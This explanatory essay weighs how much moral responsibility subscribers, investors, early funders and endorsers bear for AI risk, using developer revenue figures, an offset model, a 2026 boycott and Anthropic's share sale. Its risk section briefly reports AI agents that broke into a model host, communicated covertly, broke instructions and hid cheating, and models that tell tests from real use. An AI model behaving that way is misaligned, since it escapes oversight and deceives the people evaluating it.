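# Moral responsibility for funding, buying from or endorsing AI developers

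## The question, the contributors and the terms

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on outside supporters. Customers pay for subscriptions, investors buy shares, donors make grants, and experts tell the public which company to trust. Some researchers fear that AI systems could cause a catastrophe. If that happens, these supporters may share moral responsibility for it, much as drivers and air passengers may for climate change. Philosophers have debated the climate case for decades, and Persson and Hedlund (2021) extended the debate to AI in *The future of AI in our hands?*, asking what obligations ordinary consumers and citizens have.

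The question is how much responsibility a person bears for the danger from AI when they pay, fund or publicly endorse a developer. A developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that builds the most capable AI systems. The question is hard because the harm has not happened and may never happen, so nobody can start from the damage and work back to its causes. Support of this kind is also an indirect contribution, meaning that it affects the danger only through what the developer then chooses to do. The developer's managers could spend a subscriber's money on safety tests or on a larger data centre, and the subscriber has no say in the choice.

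*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, puts the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more and the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A million subscribers who each pay $240 a year bring in $240 million before the cost of serving them. That total is comparable to the cost of developing such a system, and each subscriber contributes one millionth of it.

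Ordinary people have asked themselves this question. The designer Matuschak (2023), in *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, wrote that he had long treated the danger as somebody else's problem, until he began to have ideas for products built on language models, the systems behind chatbots. He asked whether designing such products, or even discussing the models' potential in public, would worsen the danger enough to oblige him to stop, and he had no settled answer. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, was more decided, writing in *Cancelling GPT subscription* that paying was unjustifiable for someone with such fears, while granting that one individual had a very low chance of altering the outcome. Dickens (2025), in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, describes the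 causal link behind such worries, in which a payment raises the developer's revenue and the developer spends part of it on more powerful systems.

Others think this line of inquiry does damage. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* that moralising about individual use deflects responsibility from corporations and governments. They cite the fans who turned on Taylor Swift over her alleged use of AI in a music video. This is a fair worry about where the public directs its anger, but it does not show that individuals bear no responsibility, since the people who pay a developer can bear some even if the developer bears most of it.

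### AI risk and the dispute over its size

AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm, up to human extinction, through misuse or loss of control. Misuse means that people use a system to do harm, for instance to make a biological weapon. Loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues define it, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

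Bengio and colleagues take both misuse and loss of control seriously but don't predict that either will happen. They report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. Models had also become more likely to tell a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes in its summary of their report that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control vary widely.

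The survey covers evidence published before December 2025, and the debate has intensified since. In the summer of 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports that the agents communicated covertly on message boards, violated their instructions and covered up cheating, but it finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition. In September Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports with some dismay that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable".

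The sceptics are also well informed. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the research organisation RAND, calls such forecasts "prophecies" because each rests on assumptions that nobody can test (*No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). He and his colleagues had examined extinction by nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule it out, but found that each route would require human action and that the people involved would face large obstacles.

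Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that talk of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, draws attention and money away from harms that AI already causes. They make this argument about priorities in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. The argument gives little reason to think the long-term risk is small, and they say they take that risk seriously.

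The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing in AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* that the warnings of extinction are sincere, wrong and bad for AI safety. But they also think governments spend far too little on protection against pandemics and large cyberattacks, both of which AI can make worse, and they do not dismiss the idea that swarms of agents might take over the internet. Both contributed to the survey by Bengio and colleagues, Kapoor in its writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser, so there are people who know the evidence on both sides of the disagreement.

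Much of the disagreement about AI risk concerns extinction. A figure like Hubinger's is one person's judgement, and there are no past cases to check it against. The risk of catastrophic misuse has firmer support, and several of the sceptics accept it. A contribution carries more moral weight the larger the risk is, so two people who agree about everything else in the assessment can still reach opposite verdicts on the same $240 if one puts AI risk at 10 per cent and the other at nearly zero.

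### Kinds of responsibility

A person is causally responsible for something if they brought it about, and morally responsible if they are properly open to praise or blame for it. Someone can be causally responsible without being morally responsible. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. A young child can likewise cause a fire without being the sort of agent whom anyone could fairly hold to account.

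People also use "moral responsibility" to mean an obligation, so it helps to distinguish two kinds. Backward-looking responsibility is being open to blame or praise for what one has done, as a driver is for running a red light. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to help bring about or prevent something, such as a doctor's duty to help a fellow train passenger who collapses, even if the doctor didn't cause the collapse. Some philosophers call the forward-looking kind "remedial" because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) explains, it is concerned with putting harm right and preventing it from happening again. Persson and Hedlund use the idea a little differently, to mean the duty to steer AI's development in a good direction, and they test five principles for dividing that duty.

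No catastrophe has happened yet, so today a contributor can be responsible in the backward-looking sense only for having raised the chance of one. Raising a risk is a familiar ground for blame even when no harm follows. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anybody, for example, still did wrong by driving.

A person accused of a wrong can offer a justification or an excuse. A justification shows that the act was not wrong, as when a passer-by smashes a car window to free a child from the heat. An excuse shows that the person is not to blame for a wrong act, as when a driver hits a cyclist during an unforeseeable seizure. A chatbot subscriber offers a justification if they use the chatbot to find and report its dangerous flaws, and an excuse if they had never heard of AI risk and had no reason to look into it.

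The line between justification and excuse is less firm than the examples suggest. On the classical view, a fully excused act is wrong, but the person is not at fault. Bruno argues in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing* that the standard excuses, including ignorance, can affect whether the act was permissible. If he is right, the subscriber who could not have known may have done nothing wrong. The classical distinction is still useful in practice, because a person may repeat a justified act while the reasons for it hold, but an excuse based on ignorance no longer applies once the person learns the facts.

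The last term is arithmetical. The expected effect of an act is the sum of each possible effect multiplied by its probability:

expected effect = (probability 1 × effect 1) + (probability 2 × effect 2) + …

Suppose flipping a switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an explosion that kills 50 people, and a 1 in 100 chance of starting a sprinkler that saves three. The expected effect is 0.05 deaths caused minus 0.03 deaths prevented, a net increase of 0.02 deaths. The subtraction matters for AI because money given to a developer could raise the risk in one way and lower it in another.

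The probabilities for a coin or a well-studied machine come from repeated trials. Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities in AI forecasts come from expert opinion, and that multiplying such opinions by enormous stakes makes the result look more precise than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor accept expected-value reasoning for pandemics, where one official estimate from 2019 was that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries, but they reject it for extinction by AI. The arithmetic is sound in both cases, but we know less about the numbers that go into it for AI risk, so an honest estimate will usually be a wide range.

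### Four contributors

Four invented cases cover the main kinds of support. None of the four people writes code or trains a model. Each knows, when acting, that some serious researchers have warned of a catastrophe and others disagree.

- The subscriber pays a developer $240 a year, or $20 a month, for a chatbot and uses it for everyday work.
- The buyer puts $10,000 into a developer's shares, hoping for a good return.
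- The early funder makes a large grant to a developer while it is young and short of money, and receives a seat on its board.
- The researcher, whom colleagues and journalists respect, says in public that one developer is the safest of them all. No money changes hands.

The cases leave the developer unnamed so that the same tests apply to any company. They differ in more than the sums involved. The subscriber's money certainly reaches the developer, but the share buyer's may go to another investor who is selling. In a first public sale, such as the one Anthropic is preparing, the company itself may sell some or all of the shares. Buyers in that sale could hardly claim to be unaware of the risks, since a leaked copy of Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity", according to press reports relayed by the Los Angeles Times. The early funder gives when few others will and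 can afterwards vote on what the developer does. The effect of the researcher's endorsement depends on who listens, whether engineers choosing an employer, customers choosing a product, or legislators deciding how closely to supervise the industry.

### The steps of the assessment

The assessment puts seven questions to each contributor, in this order.

1. What does the act change? Money, votes or reputation may alter a developer's plans, and the new plans may raise AI risk, lower it or leave it where it was. The answer decides whether the contributor has any causal responsibility, and whether it is for harm or for good.
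2. How much does a very small chance of a very large harm weigh? This decides whether the expected effect is big enough to count against whatever good the act does.
3. Would others have supplied the same support anyway? If so, the act may have changed nothing, and it remains to decide whether such an act can count at all.
4. What did the contributor know and intend, and how much of the responsibility do the developer's own choices take over? This settles whether the contributor is complicit, that is, responsible for knowingly contributing to, or taking part in, a wrong that someone else commits.
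5. What reasons did the contributor have? A belief that careful developers make AI safer, for instance, may amount to a justification, to an excuse or to neither.
6. How much of the remaining responsibility falls on this one person, when thousands or millions did the same?
7. What should the contributor do now? The possible duties run from asking questions of the developer to withdrawing support or paying for work that lowers the risk.

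The causal questions come first because a contribution may have done good. If the researcher's praise moves talent and customers to a more careful developer, and AI risk falls as a result, there is no blame to divide and the researcher may deserve credit. A finding of no effect does not settle whether someone is to blame, because some philosophers hold that a person can be complicit in a wrong without making any difference to it. The buyer whose $10,000 went to another investor therefore still has to answer the questions about knowledge and intention. Questions also remain after a justified contribution. An early funder who was right to make the grant still has a seat on the board, and so has a say in what the developer does next.

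## What buying a subscription changes

A subscriber's $20 a month affects AI risk only if it leads the developer to build more capable systems than it otherwise would have, or to build the same systems sooner, which leaves less time to make them safe. The payment adds to revenue, which raises the company's valuation, the price investors put on the whole company. A higher valuation helps the company raise more capital, part of which it spends on more powerful systems.

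### From the payment to a new system

Part of a $20 monthly subscription pays for running the chatbot. Every answer takes time on expensive chips, and because the fee is flat, a heavy user may cost the developer more than they pay. Any money left over goes into the developer's general revenue, which managers can spend as they choose.

Customers can pay for most of what a developer does. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and made an operating loss of $0.7 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Its revenue therefore covered 96 per cent of its operating costs of about $17 billion, which included $8.9 billion for computing and infrastructure.

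Revenue also helps a developer raise money from investors. They buy shares in the hope of future profits, and current sales are among the few signs of those profits that they can check. Hardwareluxx's *ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, when its revenue was about $2 billion a month. That valuation was more than 35 times a year's revenue, and OpenAI raised about $5 for each $1 of yearly revenue. These figures are averages, and one more dollar from a subscriber would probably have brought in much less than $5 of investment, because investors were paying largely for products they expected OpenAI to sell years later.

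A developer with a higher valuation raises more money by selling the same fraction of itself. Selling a tenth of its shares raises $10 billion at a valuation of $100 billion, and $10.7 billion at a valuation of $107 billion. The developer can spend the extra $700 million on chips and data centres, and so train a larger system or finish one earlier.

### Whether developers are short of funds

Many people who worry about AI risk still pay for a chatbot, and a common defence is that the big developers already have all the money they want. On this argument, if OpenAI needed another billion dollars, it would sell shares to raise it. A subscriber's $20 might raise the share price very slightly, but OpenAI would then sell slightly fewer shares. Spending on AI would stay the same, and only the existing shareholders would gain, because they would keep a larger part of the company.

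The developers' large cash holdings support this argument. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and so had spent very little of its investors' money. OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet in December, according to a source quoted by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

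The reply is that investors supply this money because customers pay. Anthropic's cash was largely intact because revenue had covered its costs. Without customers, the same operations would have used up some $17 billion in six months, and investors might never have offered so much. Developers have also promised to spend far more than they have. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. According to Mint's *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO*, OpenAI had committed to some $600 billion in future spending and expected to spend its $122 billion within three years even if it met ambitious revenue targets.

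OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports the reply. After the company missed several revenue targets, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told colleagues that it might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly. Directors questioned the chief executive, Sam Altman, about his efforts to secure more computing power. Altman and Friar publicly called any suggestion that they were pulling back "ridiculous". By the end of November, however, OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had stayed at roughly $50 billion for two months. Forlini reports that the company was struggling to raise $20 billion even after lowering its valuation and the amount it sought.

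The defence is therefore stronger in a boom, when a developer can raise a fixed sum from eager investors whatever its subscribers do. If investors hesitate, the developer has to plan around what customers pay. Even then, it can make cuts elsewhere than in its most capable systems. OpenAI saved money in the spring by cutting projects such as Sora, its video generator, while it kept releasing more powerful models.

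The revenue shortfalls that worry a developer are also very large. OpenAI's annualised revenue in November was about 20 per cent below the company's own expectations. The gap was about $12.5 billion, equal to a year of revenue from 52 million subscriptions at $20 a month, so one subscriber could have closed one part in 52 million of it. That is a very small effect on average, or a very small chance of a larger one, but it would be a mistake to treat it as zero without considering how much harm is at stake.

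### Paid use, free use and purchases by institutions

Most users pay nothing. In the spring OpenAI had more than 50 million subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users, so about one user in 18 was paying. Serving free users costs money, and when chips are scarce, as they were that spring, it may take computing away from research for a while.

Free users still help the developer in other ways. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and 17 per cent of daily users were seeing them by May, according to Infobae's *Liderazgo de ChatGPT cae por debajo del 50%* (2026). A large audience also impresses investors, some of whom were unnerved when ChatGPT failed to reach a billion weekly users on schedule. Developers can also train models on users' conversations, which is why some people who cancel their subscription also stop using the free version. Moving from the $20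 plan to the free one probably removes most of a user's contribution, but not all of it.

Futurism reports that OpenAI hoped to have 112 million customers on its cheaper $8-a-month plan by the end of 2026, and expected the number of subscribers on its $20 plan to fall by roughly 80 per cent to nine million. At those numbers, the $8 plan would bring in about $10.8 billion a year and the $20 plan about $2.2 billion.

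Institutional buyers have a large influence relative to their number. Business customers supplied 40 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in the spring, and Realtid's *OpenAI missar viktigt mål inför börsnotering* reports that executives expected them to supply as much as consumers by the end of the year. A single manager who buys 1,000 licences at $20 a month commits $240,000 a year, as much as 1,000 private subscribers. An employee who uses one of those licences affects what the firm pays only if her use influences whether it renews. A person who cancels a private subscription still pays developers indirectly, through the prices of firms that use their products.

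### Dickens's offset model

Dickens tried to put a price on the whole chain. He asked how much a subscriber would have to give to AI safety charities to cancel the harm done by each $1 paid to a developer, and left open whether it is morally acceptable to cancel a harm in this way. His calculation amounts to this:

donation per $1 = valuation added × share of valuation raised as capital × (cost of offsetting all developers' harm ÷ all developers' spending)

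The valuation added times the share raised is the extra capital that $1 of revenue brings in. The fraction in brackets is the cost of offsetting one dollar of developers' spending. Using total spending lets Dickens avoid estimating how much a dollar raises the chance of extinction, or how much of it goes to research.

Dickens assumed a valuation of $7 per $1 of revenue, the ratio for typical start-ups in 2025, and noted that Anthropic had raised money that year at a valuation of 36 times its revenue. He also assumed that companies raise capital equal to 5–20 per cent of their valuation, and that AI companies would spend $66 billion in 2026. The cost of offsetting all the harm was the hardest figure to estimate. He put current spending on AI safety at $30–100 million a year and guessed that 10–100 times as much would be enough, though he admitted that money alone cannot make AI safe.

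The table shows the formula's result twice, once using the central value of each range and once using the top. The central value is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range. For a range of 5 to 20 per cent, it is 10 per cent, which is twice the bottom and half the top.

| | Central values | High values |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation added by $1 of revenue | $7 | $36 |
| Share of valuation raised as capital | 10% | 20% |
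| Extra capital | $0.70 | $7.20 |
| Cost of offsetting all the harm | $1.73 billion | $10 billion |
| Developers' spending in 2026 | $66 billion | $66 billion |
| Donation that offsets $1 | about 2 cents | about $1.09 |

Dickens gave each uncertain input a range of possible values with probabilities attached, and a computer combined them many times. Half the results were below 6 cents (the median), but the average (mean) was 87 cents. A few very large results can produce such a gap. For example, if 99 of 100 runs gave 6 cents and one gave $81, the mean would be 87 cents.

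Half of Dickens's runs fall below 6 cents, so if none exceeded $1.09, the figure in the table's high column, the mean could be at most 58 cents. His mean is higher, so it depends heavily on combinations of inputs more extreme than any he argued for. For someone who pays $240 a year, the mean implies a donation of about $209 and the central values imply about $4.

The $66 billion figure is too low. Dickens started from the roughly $63 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) had raised in 2025. He assumed that this money would last 18 months and that the three companies accounted for half of all spending. Those assumptions give $84 billion a year.

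Actual spending in 2026 was higher still. OpenAI's revenue would be $24 billion a year at its spring rate, and Forlini reports that the company expected to burn a further $45 billion in cash, so it was on course to spend about $69 billion. Anthropic would spend at least another $34 billion if its operating costs stayed at their level from the first half of the year. Together the two companies spent roughly $100 billion, not counting Google, Meta or xAI. If these two account for half of all spending, as Dickens assumed his three companies did, the total is about $200 billion. Every estimate then falls by two thirds, to 0.6 cents for the central values, 2 cents for the median and 29 cents for the mean.

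This correction may not lower the estimated harm of a subscription. Dickens set the cost of offsetting independently of how much developers spend. If tripling the spending triples the harm, offsetting that harm should also cost three times as much, and the estimates return to their original values.

His other inputs are closer to the real figures. OpenAI's round in March raised 14 per cent of its valuation, which is inside his range, and the company's valuation was close to his upper multiple of 36. But both figures describe a whole company rather than the effect of one more dollar of revenue, which may be very small in good times if the shareholder argument above is right.

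The model also leaves out one source of harm. Dickens counts the capital a developer raises because of its revenue, but not the revenue itself, which the developer can also spend. If the developer spent all of that revenue on new systems, the central estimate would rise to about 4.5 cents. The actual increase is smaller because some of the revenue pays for serving the customer.

The model is most useful for showing which numbers matter. Its central assumptions suggest a figure of a few cents per dollar, and anyone who prefers 87 cents has to defend the extreme cases that produce it.

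### The QuitGPT boycott

Individual payments are too small to observe in a developer's accounts, so it makes sense to look at what happens when many people cancel together. QuitGPT, a campaign against ChatGPT, began in late January 2026 among a few dozen left-leaning Americans in their teens and twenties. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, Scott Galloway, a marketing professor, inspired them. He had argued that a drop in OpenAI's subscriber numbers could affect the wider stock market and put pressure on the president. Like Dickens, he was relying on the link between revenue and valuation.

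The campaign's reasons were mainly political. QuitGPT objected on its website that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Donald Trump, and that the US immigration enforcement agency used an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. It also accused the company of spending heavily to prevent states from regulating AI. The boycott grew after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon at the end of February. Hours before the deal, talks between the government and Anthropic had broken down over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

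The website mentions employees who left over the leadership's "recklessness", but the organisers' complaints don't include extinction or loss of control. The organisers promised to stop once OpenAI's executives ended their donations to Trump, the Republicans and the industry's political funds. They also named Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as alternatives. A supporter who took that advice might have paid the same $20 to another developer, which changes who builds the next system without changing the total spent on it.

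Nobody has verified how many people took part in the ChatGPT boycott. The campaign claimed 17,000 sign-ups in mid-February. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reported that by 2 March it was claiming 1.5 million people had "taken action". Within days the claim had risen to 2.5 million, but KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explains that this figure combined cancellations and pledges with people who had only shared the news on social media. In June, Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) put the campaign's count of pledges to cancel at 700,000. If all of those people had been paying $20 a month and had kept their promise, OpenAI would have lost $14 million a month, or 0.7 per cent of its monthly revenue in the spring.

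Outside measurements cover the ChatGPT app rather than subscriptions. According to the market research firm Sensor Tower, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on 28 February, the day OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, as on the day before (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Daily users in the United States fell by 13 per cent that Saturday and a further 5 per cent on Sunday. Compared with the previous week, however, they were down only 2 per cent, and on Monday the worldwide number rose by 3 per cent. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart.

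App removals were still about five times as high in March as a year earlier, and more than twice as high in April. Some of that increase would be expected anyway, because the app had many more users than a year earlier. Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and there is no published figure for how many cancellations QuitGPT caused.

ChatGPT kept growing during the boycott. It had more than 1.1 billion monthly users in May, although its market share had fallen to 46.4 per cent from well over 80 per cent a year earlier because its rivals grew faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly doubled between the spring and the autumn. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott, since annual growth in monthly users fell from 168 per cent in January to 78 per cent in April, according to The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing*. But the slowdown began towards the end of 2025,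 before the boycott, and competition from Gemini and Claude explains at least part of it. The number of $20 subscribers can't be used to measure the boycott's effect either, because OpenAI already expected most of them to leave that plan as its $8 plan grew.

A boycott with a similar cause provides better evidence. In July 2020 the head of Goya, an American food company, praised Trump. Trump's opponents called for a boycott, while his supporters urged people to buy more. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2023), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, studied what households bought, which is more reliable than what people said they would do. Calls for the boycott dominated social media, yet Goya's sales rose by 22 per cent. First-time buyers, disproportionately from strongly Republican counties, drove the increase, which disappeared within three weeks.

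One case doesn't prove that boycotts never work. Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University, told reporters covering QuitGPT that small waves of cancellations rarely sway a company but large ones can put pressure on it. A chatbot is also easier to replace than a favourite brand of beans, and the rush to Claude suggests some people did switch. Any lasting effect of boycotting one developer will probably be to move customers to its rivals, which reduces AI risk only if the rivals are more careful.

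## What grants, investments and share purchases change

Grants and investments can reach a developer years before it has anything to sell, and in far larger sums than a subscription. But much of the money people spend on AI shares goes to existing shareholders rather than to a developer. The effect of an investment depends mainly on who receives the money and whether someone else would have supplied it.

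### Early money

Money matters most to a developer that has little of it and few other possible funders. OpenAI was in roughly that position in March 2017, when it was a non-profit laboratory without a product. Its founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI later said it received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from all its other donors. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave it $30 million over three years, about a fifth of the donations.

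The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the funding. Such influence may be a reason to make a grant, but the money also had effects.

Those effects are hard to estimate. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it, 33 times the size of the grant. If Microsoft would have invested anyway, the grant probably brought some of OpenAI's research forward by a matter of months, but if the research it paid for helped to convince Microsoft, the grant had a much larger effect.

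Anthropic's first investors faced a different market. The company's founders had left OpenAI with a strong reputation, and in 2021 they raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype who also funds research on AI risk. Moskovitz invested too. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, later invested $500 million in non-voting shares.

People have asked Tallinn why he invests in AI when he is so worried about it. He thinks AI would not have advanced much more slowly without him, because prominent founders have no trouble raising money. If he had refused, he believes, venture capitalists (investors who buy stakes in young companies in the hope of large profits) would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better price for the company. He grants that having investors known to care about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.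 He also admits that he hesitated, partly because investing would signal approval. Still, he does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

Tallinn owns a stake in Anthropic, so he isn't neutral, but his main claim, which is about the amount of money, is plausible because venture capitalists did fund other companies founded by former OpenAI staff. He also says that Anthropic's founders did not want the profit motive of venture capital to heavily influence their early strategy. If so, he and Moskovitz supplied something that an ordinary investor could not. His money probably changed who owned Anthropic and what those owners wanted more than it changed the company's budget. Whether that raised or lowered AI risk depends on how differently Anthropic then behaved. Tallinn says he is uncertain whether the safety work that investors like him supported made up for the extra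 development.

An investment's effects also include what the investor does with the proceeds. Tallinn's policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. For years he could raise little money for safety work from his Anthropic shares, because shares in a private company are hard to sell.

### Anthropic's share sale

In November 2026 Anthropic became the first company of its kind to sell shares to the public. In a company's first public sale, called an initial public offering (IPO), buyers mostly buy newly issued shares, and the company gets their money. This is the primary market. Later buyers on the stock exchange pay other shareholders, in what is called the secondary market.

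The public offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion in all. Some were existing shares, so Anthropic did not receive the whole sum, though reports often treat it as if it did. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026) quotes the exact numbers from the company's release, and Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, identify the sellers of the existing shares as Anthropic's seven co-founders. Seven technology companies also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares privately at the same price.

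| | Number of shares | Value at $83 | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in the public offering | 956,351,354 | $79.4 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing shares in the public offering | 23,648,646 | $2.0 billion | The co-founders |
| Private placement | about 313 million | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |

A buyer who spent $10,000 in the offering therefore sent about $9,760 to Anthropic, before bankers' fees, and $240 to its founders. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), Anthropic expected to keep $104.8 billion from the two sales after fees and expenses. It said it would use the money for computing, staff, general running costs and taxes on shares awarded to employees.

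Trading began the next morning, 19 November, at $111.50 a share. Someone who spent $10,000 at that price got 89 shares, and the money went to the seller, not to Anthropic. The seller may have been an employee or an investor taking a quick profit. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings that day.

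For the first 30 days, though, trading on the exchange could still bring the company money. Anthropic had given its banks the right to buy up to 147 million more shares in that period at the offer price of $83, worth another $12.2 billion. Banks normally use such a right if the market price stays above the offer price, and buy in the market if it falls below. People who bought shares in those weeks were helping to hold the price up, though perhaps not enough, since The Week's *Anthropic* reports that the shares fell below $83 within days.

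Anthropic was in no danger of running out of money. It already held $131.7 billion in June, and The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) puts its third-quarter operating loss at only $567 million. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports computing purchase and lease commitments of more than $70 billion over the next 12 months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and a further $450 billion by 2045. The June cash would cover the first figure almost twice. The company would have about $236 billion after the sale if it had spent none of that cash, which is a little over half of its commitments by 2030. The sale probably made little difference to the systems Anthropic will train in 2027, but it could affect later ones greatly, because a company sure of its funds can sign data centre contracts years ahead.

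### Displacing other investors or attracting them

Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were available. If our $10,000 buyer had stayed away, the banks would have given her shares to another investor and Anthropic would have received the same sum. Economists call this crowding out, because one investor displaces another. If crowding out is complete, the buyer changes only who owns the shares, but that doesn't settle whether she is to blame.

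But crowding out was only partial, because Anthropic responded to the queue by selling more shares at a higher price. It had planned to sell 801.4 million new shares at $70 to $78, which would have raised $59.3 billion at the middle of the range. It then sold 19 per cent more shares than planned and raised $79.4 billion, so the queue as a whole brought the company about $20 billion more.

Investors ordered roughly $427 billion of shares, seven times the 825 million first on offer at $74 each. If every dollar ordered enlarged the sale equally, each added about 4.7 cents, and an order for $10,000 added about $470. Large investors often ask for more shares than they want because they expect to receive fewer, so genuine demand was smaller than $427 billion and each dollar of it added more than 4.7 cents. But the price and size of an offering depend heavily on what a few big funds say they will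 pay, and the banks don't study individual orders for $10,000, which suggests that a small order added less. The $470 is best read as an average over many small buyers.

Anthropic's earlier fundraising shows the same pattern. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025) reports that the company planned to raise $5 billion in the summer of 2025, doubled its target because demand was strong, and eventually raised $13 billion. If new investors had only taken the place of others, Anthropic would have stopped at $5 billion.

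An investor can also attract others, which economists call crowding in. A respected name reassures people who have no time to examine a company themselves, and a first investor gives a young company the means to produce results that impress a second. Combining the two effects gives:

extra money for the developer = own investment − money displaced + money attracted

If an early funder gives a developer $30 million, and other donors would have given $20 million of that without her, the developer gains $10 million. If her grant also persuades investors to add $50 million, the developer gains $60 million. Mainly early, famous or expert investors can crowd in others like this. The buyer of $10,000 in shares attracts nobody, so her effect depends only on how much of other investors' money she displaces.

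The private placement shows why the size of an investment can overstate or understate how much it changes. Google and Nvidia invested $10 billion each, AMD invested $2.5 billion, and Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC invested the rest. Observer notes that Google's and AMD's purchases count towards investments they had already promised, so Anthropic could expect nearly half of the $26 billion anyway. Nvidia's purchase may have reassured other investors, but they had reason to discount its enthusiasm because it sells the chips that Anthropic needs to expand.

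### The prospectus warning and the petition

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose the risks to buyers in a document called a prospectus. In Anthropic's prospectus, 93 of the 335 pages cover risks. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quotes one sentence from it in full. The sentence describes concerns, both inside and outside the company, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people build or run it without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. Some commentators left out this condition and wrote that the company had called its own technology an existential risk.

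In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, notes that such filings normally contain long lists of risks. David Hsu of the Wharton School says in the same article that Anthropic's case goes beyond ordinary technology risk, because the company is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Anthropic, by contrast, presented the offering as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

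The warning did not visibly put investors off, perhaps for a financial reason. Mowshowitz, comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, remarks that the two perform identically if AI kills everyone. Extinction would also make a supermarket's shares as worthless as an AI developer's, so a buyer who cares only about returns compares investments by what they pay in the futures in which people survive. There is therefore no reason to expect the market to charge a developer more for capital merely because its products might end the world. Lawsuits and new regulation after a smaller disaster would hurt the developer in particular, and a careful buyer would allow for those.

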